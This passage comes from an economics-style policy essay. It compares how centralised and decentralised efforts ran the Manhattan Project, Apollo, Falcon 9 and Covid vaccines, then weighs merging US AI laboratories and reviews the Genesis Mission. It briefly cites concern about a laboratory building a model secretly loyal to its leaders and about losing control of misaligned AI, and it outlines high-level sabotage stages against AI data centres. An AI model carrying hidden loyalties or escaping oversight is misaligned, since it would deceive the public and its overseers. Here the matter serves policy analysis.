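The polyarchy funds 32 more of every hundred good projects, but also 48 more of every hundred bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, it does better only when a good project gains more than 1.5 times what a bad one loses. If one project in ten is good, the gain has to be more than 13.5 times the loss. Exploratory research can meet that standard, because a failed experiment loses only its budget while a success may create an industry. A nuclear power station probably can't, so it makes sense to require several officials to approve one.

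These figures assume that reviewers judge the same way under both systems, but Sah and Stiglitz showed that reviewers have reason to be stricter in a polyarchy. A firm there knows that nobody will check its approvals and that other firms have already turned down some of the projects it sees. In an example with equal gains and losses, they found that with this stricter screening the polyarchy does better whenever good projects are in the minority, as is probably normal in research. The result is only suggestive because it depends on the kind of errors they assumed.

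The history of the jet engine shows how useful a second opinion can be. In June 1940 the US National Academy of Sciences announced that the turbojet was technically infeasible, although a German company had secretly flown one the year before. According to *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (Harrison 2004), the British inventor Frank Whittle wrote on a passage from the report, "Good thing I was too stupid to know this." Whittle had sponsors in Britain, so the academy's mistake didn't stop him.

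### Duplication, delay and urgency

Leaving a job to independent firms can also waste money or time. *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay* (Bolton and Farrell, 1990) examines the case where several firms could do a job but only one is needed, and each knows its own costs better than anyone else does. Two firms may both go ahead, so that one wastes its money, or each may wait for the other, so that the job is late. A planner can avoid both problems by choosing a firm immediately, but may choose a more expensive one.

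In a simplified example with invented figures, a plant is worth $100 million. Each of two firms is equally likely to be able to build it for $20 million or $60 million, and only that firm knows its own cost. A planner who picks a firm at random pays $40 million on average, for an average net gain of $60 million.

If nobody directs the firms, suppose that a cheap firm builds at once, while an expensive one waits to see what its rival does. There are three possible outcomes:

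- Both firms are cheap (25 percent). Both build, and the net gain is $60 million.
- One firm is cheap (50 percent). It builds alone, and the net gain is $80 million.
- Both firms are expensive (25 percent). Nobody builds at first. If waiting does no harm and one of them builds later, the net gain is $40 million.

The firms average $65 million, which is more than the planner's $60 million. If the plant is useless unless someone starts immediately, the last outcome is worth nothing and the firms' average falls to $55 million, which is less than the planner gains. The planner also does better when the possible costs are close together. If they are $35 million and $45 million, the planner still gains $60 million, while the firms average less than $54 million even when waiting is harmless.

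Bolton and Farrell concluded that decentralisation is undesirable when a problem is urgent and private knowledge matters little. They also found that the coordination problem disappears when there are very many firms and everyone knows how costs are distributed, but frontier AI has too few developers for that. Their analysis is a good theoretical argument for mobilisation and describes much of the war economy of 1942 well.

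This argument applies less well to research, because it assumes that any firm that builds the plant will succeed, which makes a second plant a waste. When nobody knows what will work, a second attempt protects against the failure of the first. If the research is urgent, there is no time to try designs in turn, so it makes sense to start several at once. The best arrangement might then be a director who commissions several designs and ensures they differ. But the director also has to give up on the designs that fail, which is difficult for a reason that economists have studied closely.

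### Why a single funder keeps paying for failures

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist countries rarely went bankrupt, because the state rescued them. He called this a soft budget constraint: an organisation expects a rescue if its project fails, and behaves accordingly. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy Under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, used the idea to explain why centralised economies innovated well in some industries and badly in others. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, set out the argument step by step. The figures here are invented:

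1. A funder pays $10 million for research and then $30 million for development. Nobody knows at the start whether the project will be cheap or expensive to finish.
2. A cheap project is now complete and brings in $60 million on average, a gain of $20 million.
3. An expensive project needs another $40 million. Its total cost will be $80 million, so it was a mistake to start it.
4. By this point the first $40 million is gone. Spending another $40 million to receive $60 million is worthwhile, so a sensible funder pays.

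The researchers find out after the first stage whether their project is the expensive kind. If they expected the funder to refuse more money later, they would stop then, because they gain nothing from an unfinished project. The loss would be $10 million. Because they expect the funder to rescue the project, they keep quiet and carry on, and the loss is $20 million. The funder would like to threaten to cut them off, but the researchers wouldn't believe it.

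Having several investors can make the threat to end bad projects believable, because poor coordination among them makes a rescue harder. In one version of the argument, a project that needs more money has to find a new lender, who can't see how well the first lender supervised the work. Because the new lender takes a share of the proceeds, the first has less reason to supervise, and the rescue may no longer be worthwhile for anyone. In another, the investors know different things about how to continue and can't agree on a plan.

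A central funder that can't stop projects later has to be more careful about starting them, so it sets up committees to screen proposals, which takes time and eliminates some good ideas. Qian and Xu argue that it also pays for fewer parallel projects. Committees do reasonably well when experts already understand the principles, as they did in aerospace, but badly when a field is new, as computing was in the 1950s. Screening proposals and funding fewer of them also does more harm when early research is cheap, because it is then better to start many projects and drop most of them. Nelson recommended parallel development in the same circumstances.

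The historical record broadly fits this. According to Guo, Huang and colleagues in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, Kornai counted 87 revolutionary innovations during the Soviet Union's lifetime, 86 of which came from capitalist economies. The capitalist countries led partly because together they had a much larger economy and many more scientists. The count also doesn't show which feature of capitalism was responsible.

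Soviet jet research is a partial counterexample. Harrison found records of 18 major jet and rocket aviation projects from 1932 to 1946 in Soviet defence industry files, and thought the Soviet Union may have been unusual in how many alternatives it pursued at once. Inventors competed for state money, sometimes by lobbying as much as by results. Between 1944 and 1946, once most of the uncertainty was gone, the authorities ended the competition and went back to giving orders. A dictatorship can therefore pursue many designs at once, at least when its army badly wants the result.

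Large companies can have soft budgets too. A technology company that pays for an AI laboratory out of its own profits is a single funder, and may find it as hard to abandon a failing model as a ministry would. Maskin and Xu discuss research suggesting that risky projects are better financed by several outside investors, as in venture capital. But a state project that officials had declared essential to national survival would probably be even harder to cancel.

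### The Manhattan Project's rival designs

To make a bomb from uranium, the Manhattan Project had to separate uranium-235, less than 1 percent of natural uranium, from a chemically identical form that is only slightly heavier. It could also make plutonium, a new element, in a nuclear reactor. In May 1942 a scientific committee reviewed three ways of separating uranium and the plutonium route. It couldn't tell which was best and recommended pursuing all four, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, warned that anyone who dropped a method might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

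The project's leaders also cancelled work quickly. Vibration kept breaking Westinghouse's model centrifuge, and in November 1942, six months after the review, the leaders abandoned the centrifuge method. They could do this because three other methods remained. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, sent these to full-scale construction without pilot plants, which saved time but led to leaks, short circuits and long shutdowns.

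By the spring of 1944, both remaining methods of separating uranium were in serious trouble. Thermal diffusion, which the leaders had already rejected, helped save the uranium bomb. A government committee had decided in 1940 that this method, which separates uranium between a hot pipe and a cold one, was not worth pursuing. Conant and his colleague Vannevar Bush reconsidered it in 1942 and thought it would take too long. But the Navy, which President Roosevelt had told the project to exclude, kept paying the physicist Philip Abelson to develop it, mainly because it wanted nuclear power for submarines.

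Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that Abelson's slightly enriched uranium could feed the other plants. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to get a plant with 2,142 columns running, compared with 100 columns in Abelson's. By the spring of 1945 the uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation, none of which had produced enough by itself.

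Both sides of the mobilisation debate can use this episode. A single director could join rival methods into one production line, whereas competing companies would first have had to agree on prices and share secrets. Lenfle considers this the project's neglected lesson, because most work on parallel development assumes that the manager picks one winner. But thermal diffusion survived only because the project was not the government's sole funder of uranium research. The Navy served as a real example of Sah and Stiglitz's second reviewer within the same government, and if Bush and Conant had controlled the Navy's budget as well, they might have ended Abelson's work.

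The bomb itself needed a back-up design too. Los Alamos first planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a gun. In July 1944, measurements confirmed that plutonium from reactors would start reacting too early for the gun to work, which put the whole investment in plutonium at risk. Oppenheimer had kept a small group working on implosion, which compresses the plutonium with explosives. Within two weeks he reorganised the laboratory around it, and the United States used an implosion bomb at Nagasaki.

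Private companies did most of the building. Groves recruited DuPont for the plutonium work, Stone & Webster to build the electromagnetic plant and Tennessee Eastman to run it. The companies gave him outside opinions as well as labour. DuPont, for example, told him it thought success by 1945 was unlikely.

The Manhattan Project was therefore centralised in its goal, money and priorities, but not in its choice of design. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes a paper co-written by Lenfle, which found that the first ballistic missile projects also combined parallel trials with trial and error. Experienced project managers reacted "with distaste" when they heard how the Manhattan Project was really done.

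### The race to the Moon

The Moon race is the hardest case for the view that democracies win by decentralising. In May 1961 President Kennedy promised to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA controlled the design, the budget and the schedule, which is degree 5 on the scale of state direction. At the peak about 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, most of them for private contractors.

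NASA considered several designs, but mostly on paper. One was to fly a huge rocket directly to the Moon, and another was to assemble the spacecraft in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at one of NASA's research centres, argued for leaving the main ship in lunar orbit and sending down a small lander, and went over his superiors' heads when they ignored him. NASA chose his plan in July 1962. It could commit to one design early because the physics of spaceflight was well understood, so its engineers could settle by calculation much of what the Manhattan Project had to settle by building factories. This fits Qian and Xu's explanation of why central direction suits aerospace.

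The Soviet effort was less unified than the American one. State design bureaux, each under a powerful chief designer, competed for the favour of political leaders. The government formally approved a Moon landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. It gave the landing to Sergei Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to his rival Vladimir Chelomei, with different rockets. Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, disagreed with Korolev about fuel and would not build engines for Korolev's N1. Korolev turned to a maker of aircraft engines, whose rocket engines were smaller, so the N1's first stage needed thirty, compared with five for the American Saturn V.

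The N1 failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. NASA had fired the Saturn V's complete first stage on the ground before flying it, but the Soviet programme never built a stand to do the same for the N1. The Soviet leadership didn't end the project until 1974, when it put Glushko in charge of Korolev's old bureau, five years after Americans landed on the Moon.

Rivalry between the Soviet design bureaux had some of the drawbacks of parallel development without all the benefits. The bureaux divided scarce money and talent, and nobody with the necessary authority compared their designs early and closed the losing ones. The comparison with the American programme doesn't isolate the effect of organisation, since the Soviet Union was poorer, started its Moon programme later and lost Korolev in 1966. It had also beaten the United States to the first satellite and the first man in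 orbit with many of the same people. But the Moon race shows that a democracy can run a centralised project well and that an autocracy can fail to centralise one.

Apollo doesn't show that a democracy needed to mobilise to win. No company in the 1960s could have sold a Moon landing, so there was no private effort to compare with Apollo.

### Buying the Falcon 9

Four decades later NASA tried the opposite approach for a more modest task, carrying cargo to the International Space Station. In 2006 it agreed to pay SpaceX up to $278 million and Rocketplane Kistler up to $207 million to help them develop rockets and spacecraft. It paid a fixed sum each time a company reached an agreed milestone. The companies had to find the rest of the money themselves and owned what they developed. This is close to degree 2, though NASA also contributed to the development costs.

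Kistler failed to raise enough private money, so NASA ended the agreement in October 2007 after paying about $32 million. NASA used most of the remaining money to bring in a replacement, Orbital Sciences. The milestones had solved the problem Maskin and Xu describe, because Kistler's survival depended on outside investors as well as NASA, and NASA could stop paying Kistler without giving up its goal.

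SpaceX's Falcon 9 first flew in 2010, and its Dragon capsule reached the International Space Station in 2012. SpaceX said the rocket cost about $300 million to develop. In 2011, NASA estimated that developing it by the agency's traditional method would have cost between about $1.4 billion and $4 billion, depending on the assumptions, so even the lowest estimate was more than four times SpaceX's figure.

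The public role was still essential. In 2008, SpaceX was almost bankrupt after three failed launches of a smaller rocket when NASA awarded it a $1.6 billion contract to deliver cargo. The company could also draw on decades of public research into rocket engines.

NASA's next purchase shows the value of a second supplier. In 2014 it hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts, paying Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion. Boeing had far more experience, and NASA might well have chosen it if it had wanted only one supplier. SpaceX flew its first astronauts in 2020. Boeing didn't until 2024, and its capsule developed faults and returned without its crew. Because the price was fixed, Boeing had to pay for most of the overruns, which came to about $2 billion.

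Fixed-price contracts suit services that the buyer can describe and check. NASA, for example, could tell whether cargo had arrived. A fixed-price contract for superintelligence would be much harder to write, because the buyer and seller would have to agree on what counted as delivery and no bidder could estimate the cost.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The United States launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get vaccines made faster than normal commercial caution would allow. Officials backed six vaccines, two from each of three technologies, so that four would remain if one technology failed. The government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and used priority ratings under the Defense Production Act to get supplies to the factories. Companies did the development and ran most of the trials, so the programme combined degrees 2, 3 and 4.

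Two vaccines received authorisation in December 2020. Both used messenger RNA, a technology that no regulator had previously approved for a vaccine, and both were about 95 percent effective in trials. A third vaccine followed in February 2021. The other three were late or never reached American patients, so an official who had backed only one or two could easily have chosen badly. The original hope was for 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

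In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes Warp Speed as a better model for AI than the Manhattan Project. He gives the programme too much credit when he says it produced the RNA vaccines in a year. BioNTech had designed its vaccine by early 2020, and its partner Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed, though it received a $1.95 billion advance order. Moderna depended much more on public money and government scientists. The programme's main contribution was to guarantee demand and remove the financial risk of building early, much as the Defense Plant Corporation had done.

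China also ran projects in parallel, supporting five vaccine technologies at both state-owned and private companies. It gave general approval to a vaccine from the state-owned firm Sinopharm on 31 December 2020, less than three weeks after the first American authorisation, and had been vaccinating some workers since the summer. By the end of 2021 it had administered more than 2.7 billion doses. Sinopharm's vaccine was about 79 percent effective, while one from the private company Sinovac was 51 percent effective in a Brazilian trial, although trials in different places are not strictly comparable. Three doses of Sinovac's vaccine later gave good protection against severe disease.

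The most successful Chinese vaccines used killed virus, a method manufacturers had understood for decades. China did not authorise a messenger RNA vaccine of its own until March 2023. This fits the pattern Qian and Xu describe, in which central direction works better with familiar science than with new. But it is only one example, and Chinese companies had been working on messenger RNA since 2020.

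Russia was first to register a vaccine, in August 2020, when the state-run Gamaleya Institute had tested Sputnik V on only 76 people. A large trial later reported 91.6 percent effectiveness, but outside scientists questioned the data, and many Russians didn't trust the vaccine. In mid-2021 fewer than a fifth of Russians had received a first dose. Registering Sputnik V before the large trial saved time, but it also made people slower to take the vaccine.

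### What the successful projects had in common

| Project | Who directed it | Designs pursued | Who built it | What happened to failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manhattan Project | US Army | Five routes to bomb material, two main bomb designs | Private contractors | Leaders dropped the centrifuge and the plutonium gun |
| Apollo | NASA | One, after comparing several on paper | Private contractors | NASA rejected alternatives before building them |
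| Soviet Moon landing | Party leaders and rival bureaux | Overlapping rockets | State bureaux | N1 continued until 1974 |
| Falcon 9 | NASA as customer | Two suppliers | Private companies | NASA ended Kistler's agreement |
| Warp Speed | US government | Six vaccines, three technologies | Private companies | Trials and regulators decided |
| China's vaccines | Chinese state | Five technologies | State and private companies | Weaker vaccines stayed in use |

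All the successful programmes had a target that outsiders could check, such as an explosion, a landing, a delivery or fewer infections. The Soviet Moon programme eventually had one too but still failed, so a clear target isn't enough. Running several designs in parallel mattered most where the science was new. Apollo mostly ran one design because its engineers could work out so much in advance.

The clearest difference between the American projects and the Soviet one is that the Americans could shut down failing efforts, partly because they had alternatives. Groves could drop the centrifuge, and NASA could drop Kistler, without abandoning the goal. A government that has put everything into one project can stop it only by giving up the goal. Merging the AI laboratories would therefore have a serious drawback unless the merged organisation kept rival teams and was willing to close the ones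 that failed.

The evidence for private builders is weaker. All the American projects used them, but a capitalist country would find it hard not to, and the Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb by 1949 with state organisations and stolen designs. Private companies were most useful where they risked their own money, as with the Falcon 9, or already knew how to make something the government didn't.

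None of these features corresponds to a particular degree of state direction, since the successes ranged from about degree 2 to degree 5. The cases are too few and too famous to show how often each approach works, but they suggest that the degree of direction matters less than whether somebody can compare the results and act on them.

Several private developers are already competing at the frontier of AI in 2026, so a government doesn't need to take over to have parallel attempts. A clear target is harder to find. Laye wants the government to define one, and suggests aiming for an AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one. He also describes a workshop where many forecasters and AI policy experts doubted that the government could manage such an effort directly, because the talent is specialised and already works for private firms. They saw a clearer role for the government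 in protecting the laboratories from spies.

The main weakness of private competition is that the leading laboratories use similar methods and could all fail for the same reason. Chessen and Martell want public money for different approaches, partly because China might find one that works better. The earlier arithmetic supports their proposal. Three similar attempts with a shared obstacle have a 52.5 percent chance of producing at least one success, and a fourth of the same kind raises it to 56 percent. If the fourth attempt avoids the obstacle, the chance rises to 62 percent, even if that attempt has only a 20 percent chance of success on its own. A government could pay for it at degree 1, through research grants.

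## Merging Western AI laboratories into one project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan would put the leading American AI laboratories under one chain of command. Such a merger is degree 5 on the scale of state direction. The United States would give up several independent attempts at AGI in return for pooled chips and researchers, and perhaps better protection against spies.

### How much time would pooled compute save?

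Suppose that three laboratories have equal compute and that the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. If they merged, the combined project could immediately do a run three times as large as any of them could alone. A single laboratory would need ln 3 / ln 4 = 0.79 years, or about 9.5 months, to grow that much. The merged project gets this advantage only once, because its compute then grows at the same rate as before. A delay of 9.5 months for security clearances and a move to a guarded site would cancel the advantage.

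The gain from merging depends on how fast training runs are growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Haydn Belfield wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that by 2030 a training run could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That is about 3.7-fold growth a year over seven years.

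| Growth per year | Value of tripling compute | Value of doubling compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7 times | 10.1 months | 6.4 months |
| 4 times | 9.5 months | 6.0 months |
| 5 times | 8.2 months | 5.2 months |

The last column is for unequal laboratories. If the leader already has half the compute, merging with the others only doubles what it has.

These gains are about as long as the wait for a security clearance. In late 2024, an American top-secret clearance took around eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. The laboratories wouldn't have to stop work for all of that time, since officials could clear people in stages while training continued at existing sites. But a project that also needed an act of Congress and a new campus could easily lose more time than it gained.

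The calculation leaves out several factors, some for a merger and some against. Each laboratory probably knows some training methods that the others don't, and pooling these could be worth more than pooling the chips. But the chips are not easy to combine. Google trains its models on processors of its own design, while other developers rely on Nvidia's or Amazon's, and a training run spread over distant sites loses time moving data between them.

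Laboratories also use much of their compute to serve customers. A merged project could use those chips for one huge training run instead, but it would lose the revenue that helps pay for the next data centre, so its compute might grow more slowly. If growth fell from fourfold to threefold a year, an independent laboratory that started with a third as much compute and kept growing fourfold would overtake the merged project after ln 3 / ln (4/3) = 3.8 years.

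Rising costs might force the laboratories to merge without any government decision. Belfield expected the largest training runs to need hundreds of billions of dollars, which almost no company could raise. Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, doubts in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that this would leave only one project. It points out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the market and both make money. In 2026 several companies could still afford to compete.

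### Would one project be harder to steal from?

Aschenbrenner, worried about Chinese theft, predicted that AGI secrets would soon deserve as much protection as the B-21 bomber's blueprints. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts his forecasts of rapid progress and AI's military importance but rejects the conclusion that the state must take over. Tanks, missiles and the factories that make them all depend on electricity, yet no government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity. Private companies also make most of the steel, explosives and computers that armies use. Governments buy these openly and keep only the last few steps of weapons production secret.

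Aschenbrenner and Tabarrok disagree about how much must be added to a general AI model to make it useful to an army. Tabarrok noted that GPT-4 alone solved about 2 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench, a test of real software repairs. Devin, a product that added software to a model so it could act as an agent, solved between 14 and 23 percent. If the additions matter that much, officials can guard them and leave the models to the market. This evidence is weaker now because developers train their general models to act as agents, so the models need much less added software from other companies.

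Tabarrok's comparison of AI with electricity is also a poor guide to theft. Someone who steals the plans for a power station still has to build it, whereas anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model and use it to help develop the next one. The comparison therefore suits data centres and chip factories better than models. His broader point still holds, because the state can help a company protect its models without owning the company.

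The companies needed help with security when Belfield was writing. He reported that none had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Companies might need support from intelligence agencies to reach the top two levels, which are meant to stop governments.

Forethought thinks that a merged project would, all else equal, be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more government expertise. But the government could provide the same expertise to several companies, or require them to meet the same standard. A merged project would also attract more determined spies, and sooner. If it grew larger than the separate laboratories combined, it might have more people and buildings to guard.

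The Manhattan Project shows that a secret state project can still leak badly. General Groves divided the work so that most employees knew only their own part. But Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British scientists, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

Groves accepted foreign scientists because he needed them, and an AI project would need them too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that a large fraction of its top researchers would necessarily be Chinese nationals. American clearances normally go only to citizens. Officials would have to choose between making exceptions, which would increase the risk of theft, and losing some of the talent the merger was supposed to pool.

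### How might China respond?

A merger is meant to widen the American lead, but Forethought finds its effect on the race unclear because China could respond in many ways. China might merge its own laboratories, which would shrink the lead if it did so more efficiently than the United States. It might also try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

Speeding up early could also make the race less intense later, because a country that is further ahead can more easily slow down at the most dangerous stage, between AI that matches people and AI that far exceeds them. But Forethought adds that a government that created a project to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause that project, however large its lead.

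Secrecy is unlikely to prevent a Chinese response. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. A merger of several of the world's best-known companies would be much harder to hide.

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, expect a rival to do more than compete. They think that China would see a project aimed at superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the United States kept control of the AI or lost it, and would sabotage it. They describe several stages:

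1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or blackmailed employees quietly damage training runs.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power stations.
4. Missiles destroy the data centres.

The government could build the project underground to protect it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would then take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and insiders could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that rival states can already sabotage each other's AI projects in this way, and they call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If so, private laboratories are at risk too. But an attack on a state project would be easier to justify, because the project's purpose would be public, and easier to carry out, because satellites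 could find the chips gathered in one place.

The history of nuclear weapons offers limited support for this prediction. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of those countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet programme in the 1940s. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, it considered crippling China's in the early 1960s but never did. China would have even more reason to be careful about bombing the United States.

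The quieter stages are more plausible. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so engineers might not recognise sabotage, and a few spoiled runs could use up the 9.5 months the merger gained.

Better security could make such a confrontation more dangerous. The plan in *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on each side being able to disrupt the other's projects without starting a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, a rival could threaten only missile strikes. A merged project with excellent security would keep its secrets but might leave China to choose between accepting defeat and using force.

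### Who would control it?

Forethought tentatively judges that merging would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. If a laboratory today hides a serious flaw, or builds a model that is secretly loyal to its own leaders, its competitors have the skill and motive to expose it. Competition also pushes laboratories to sell their best models widely and cheaply. A merged project would face neither pressure, and it would work more closely with the White House than several companies could. Forethought fears that a small group could use it to take power permanently.

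Congress could require the project to sell access to its models and accept outside checks. But the people in charge might be able to drop such rules later. A company that stops selling its best models loses customers to a competitor, whether or not anyone enforces a rule.

Wide access also matters if winning means keeping whole industries, since companies have to use AI to benefit from it. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, warns that secrecy could put the public off AI. It gives the example of nuclear power, which caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust, partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons.

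Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy correctly illustrates the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and most Americans are uncomfortable with this, according to polls. Similarly, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. A merger would move those decisions from several people to one.

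Aschenbrenner would answer that this one person should be an elected president, not a chief executive. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut the project's funding, but the public has no similar control over a company. This is a good argument as long as the project remains weaker than the institutions that supervise it, and Forethought worries about what happens if it doesn't. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to approve a launch, and a merged project could require the same for its most important decisions.

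The analogy with the Manhattan Project is less helpful for understanding how AI does harm. A bomb destroys its target directly, whereas Gibbons expects most of the harm from AI to come later, when people misuse models that a developer has released. The Manhattan Project's managers never had to decide whether to release the bomb to the public, so we can learn little from them about one of the hardest decisions an AI project would face.

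Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute expects politics to distort the management of any government-controlled AI company. The Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer also quotes the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that regulators come to protect the companies they rely on. A government with just one AI laboratory would rely on it completely. Kahn later ran the board that set American air fares and concluded that the only remedy for such protection was to abolish the board.

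Thierer is separately concerned about free speech, because people increasingly use AI to find information and officials who controlled the leading models could influence what the public learns. He also argues that government direction would weaken the United States against China by reducing private investment and experimentation, though he does not estimate by how much.

A supporter of a merger could object that most of Thierer's examples involve long-term control of established industries such as airlines and broadcasting, while a crash programme would last only a few years. But emergency powers can outlast the emergency. The Army handed its nuclear work to a civilian commission at the start of 1947, but American companies could not own nuclear fuel until 1964.

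Forethought acknowledges that its case against a merger could be wrong. It may be impossible to protect several laboratories at once, or to stop them from neglecting safety as they compete. China may also be unable to speed up because it lacks chips, which deserves particular attention because its shortage of advanced chips is real. The case for a merger would also be stronger if the danger of losing control of AI were greater than Forethought believes. It puts the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Forethought regards how well a project is run as much more important than the number of projects.

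### Sharing a project with allies

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, in a public-private partnership with heavily guarded facilities. They would start with a pilot project and invest more if it worked. Later they would bring in the remaining private projects and negotiate agreements with adversaries. Countries would have a strong reason to join, because membership would give them access to advanced chips. Belfield thinks other countries would see such a project as more legitimate and less threatening than one run by a company or a single state.

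The pilot is an attractive part of the plan because governments could learn how long clearances and relocation take while the existing laboratories kept working. They would lose little if the pilot failed.

The plan's main weakness is how long it would take. Belfield says building such institutions may take years or decades, whereas Aschenbrenner expected a government project by 2027 or 2028. Allies might also doubt that the United States would keep sharing. Britain merged much of its bomb research into the Manhattan Project under a 1943 agreement, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most of the cooperation. Britain then had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

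Forethought suggests a more limited central project that would only do the initial, most expensive stage of training and test the models for safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would preserve competition between products and give the public better access, but one organisation would still be in charge of the basic design, where a shared mistake would do the most damage.

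### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a US AI programme, by executive order on 24 November 2025. Members of his administration likened its scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025). The programme aims to use AI to speed up scientific research and to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade.

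The Department of Energy runs the Genesis Mission through its national laboratories. It is building a shared platform that combines scientific data, AI models, supercomputers and automated laboratories, and it funds research teams to work on a list of national challenges, which grew from 26 to 33 in the first year. The department's first awards, in December 2025, were worth $320 million and went largely to national laboratories, as Clare Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* notes that most of the early funding came from the department's regular budget, including money for work that its Office of Science was already supporting.

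In March 2026 the department offered another $293 million and received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In October it announced 12 larger awards worth $159 million, an average of about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a varied set of projects. For example, Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its experimental fusion machine, the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures, and Harvard leads a project on error correction for quantum computers.

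By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). The department had also brought a new supercomputer, Lux, into operation in less than a year. Slides in its *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) show that it built Lux with the chipmaker AMD and was planning two more machines with Oracle and Nvidia.

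These first-year results are mostly grants, partnerships and equipment. The department's examples of scientific benefits are still forecasts. One system, for example, is supposed to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in a day. A year is too short to judge whether American science has become more productive.

The Genesis Mission is also small compared with the projects that officials liken it to. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Even if spent in a single year, that would be about 4 percent of what a programme with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost today. Darío Gil, the official in charge, told Wilkinson that a lack of money was preventing the mission from having as much effect as it should.

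The Genesis Mission does not merge any AI laboratories. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy re-organization* (2025) lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business as separate collaborators, and they still compete with each other. About 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium by November 2026, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. The government does not choose which frontier models these companies train, and their researchers have not moved to a secret site.

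Zhang Zhipeng objects in the opinion article *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* that Washington is queuing like a customer for technology it neither controls nor understands. He is right that the government is a customer, but that is a weakness only if the mission's purpose is to control frontier AI. A commentary in China-US Focus also rejects the comparison, but describes the mission as a way to fund long-term basic research that companies avoid. Funding such research is a traditional job for the state, and most of the mission belongs at degree 1, with some purchasing at degree 2 and publicly owned computers at degree 3.

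Congress has been reluctant to pay for even this much. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget year, and both chambers rejected this. A November Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, according to Wilkinson. A merged frontier project that stopped selling its models would need hundreds of times as much public money every year to keep building at the pace of 2026.

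## Power grids, computers and the internet

Companies, universities and public bodies developed electricity, computers and the internet without a master plan, and governments paid for particular parts. Maxwell Tabarrok pointed out that no government ran a Manhattan Project for electricity. Britain did come fairly close when it built its national grid. All three technologies became valuable because millions of people used them, so they are a better guide than the atomic bomb to a contest that depends on how widely a technology spreads.

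### Electricity in American cities and on farms

Thomas Edison opened New York's first central power station in 1882, and private companies went on to wire most American cities. City governments let them run cables along the streets. From 1907, states began giving each company a protected territory in return for control over its prices. A company with a protected territory was a safe investment, so it could borrow cheaply to build big power stations. Farms got much less out of this arrangement, as the Census Bureau's historical statistics show:

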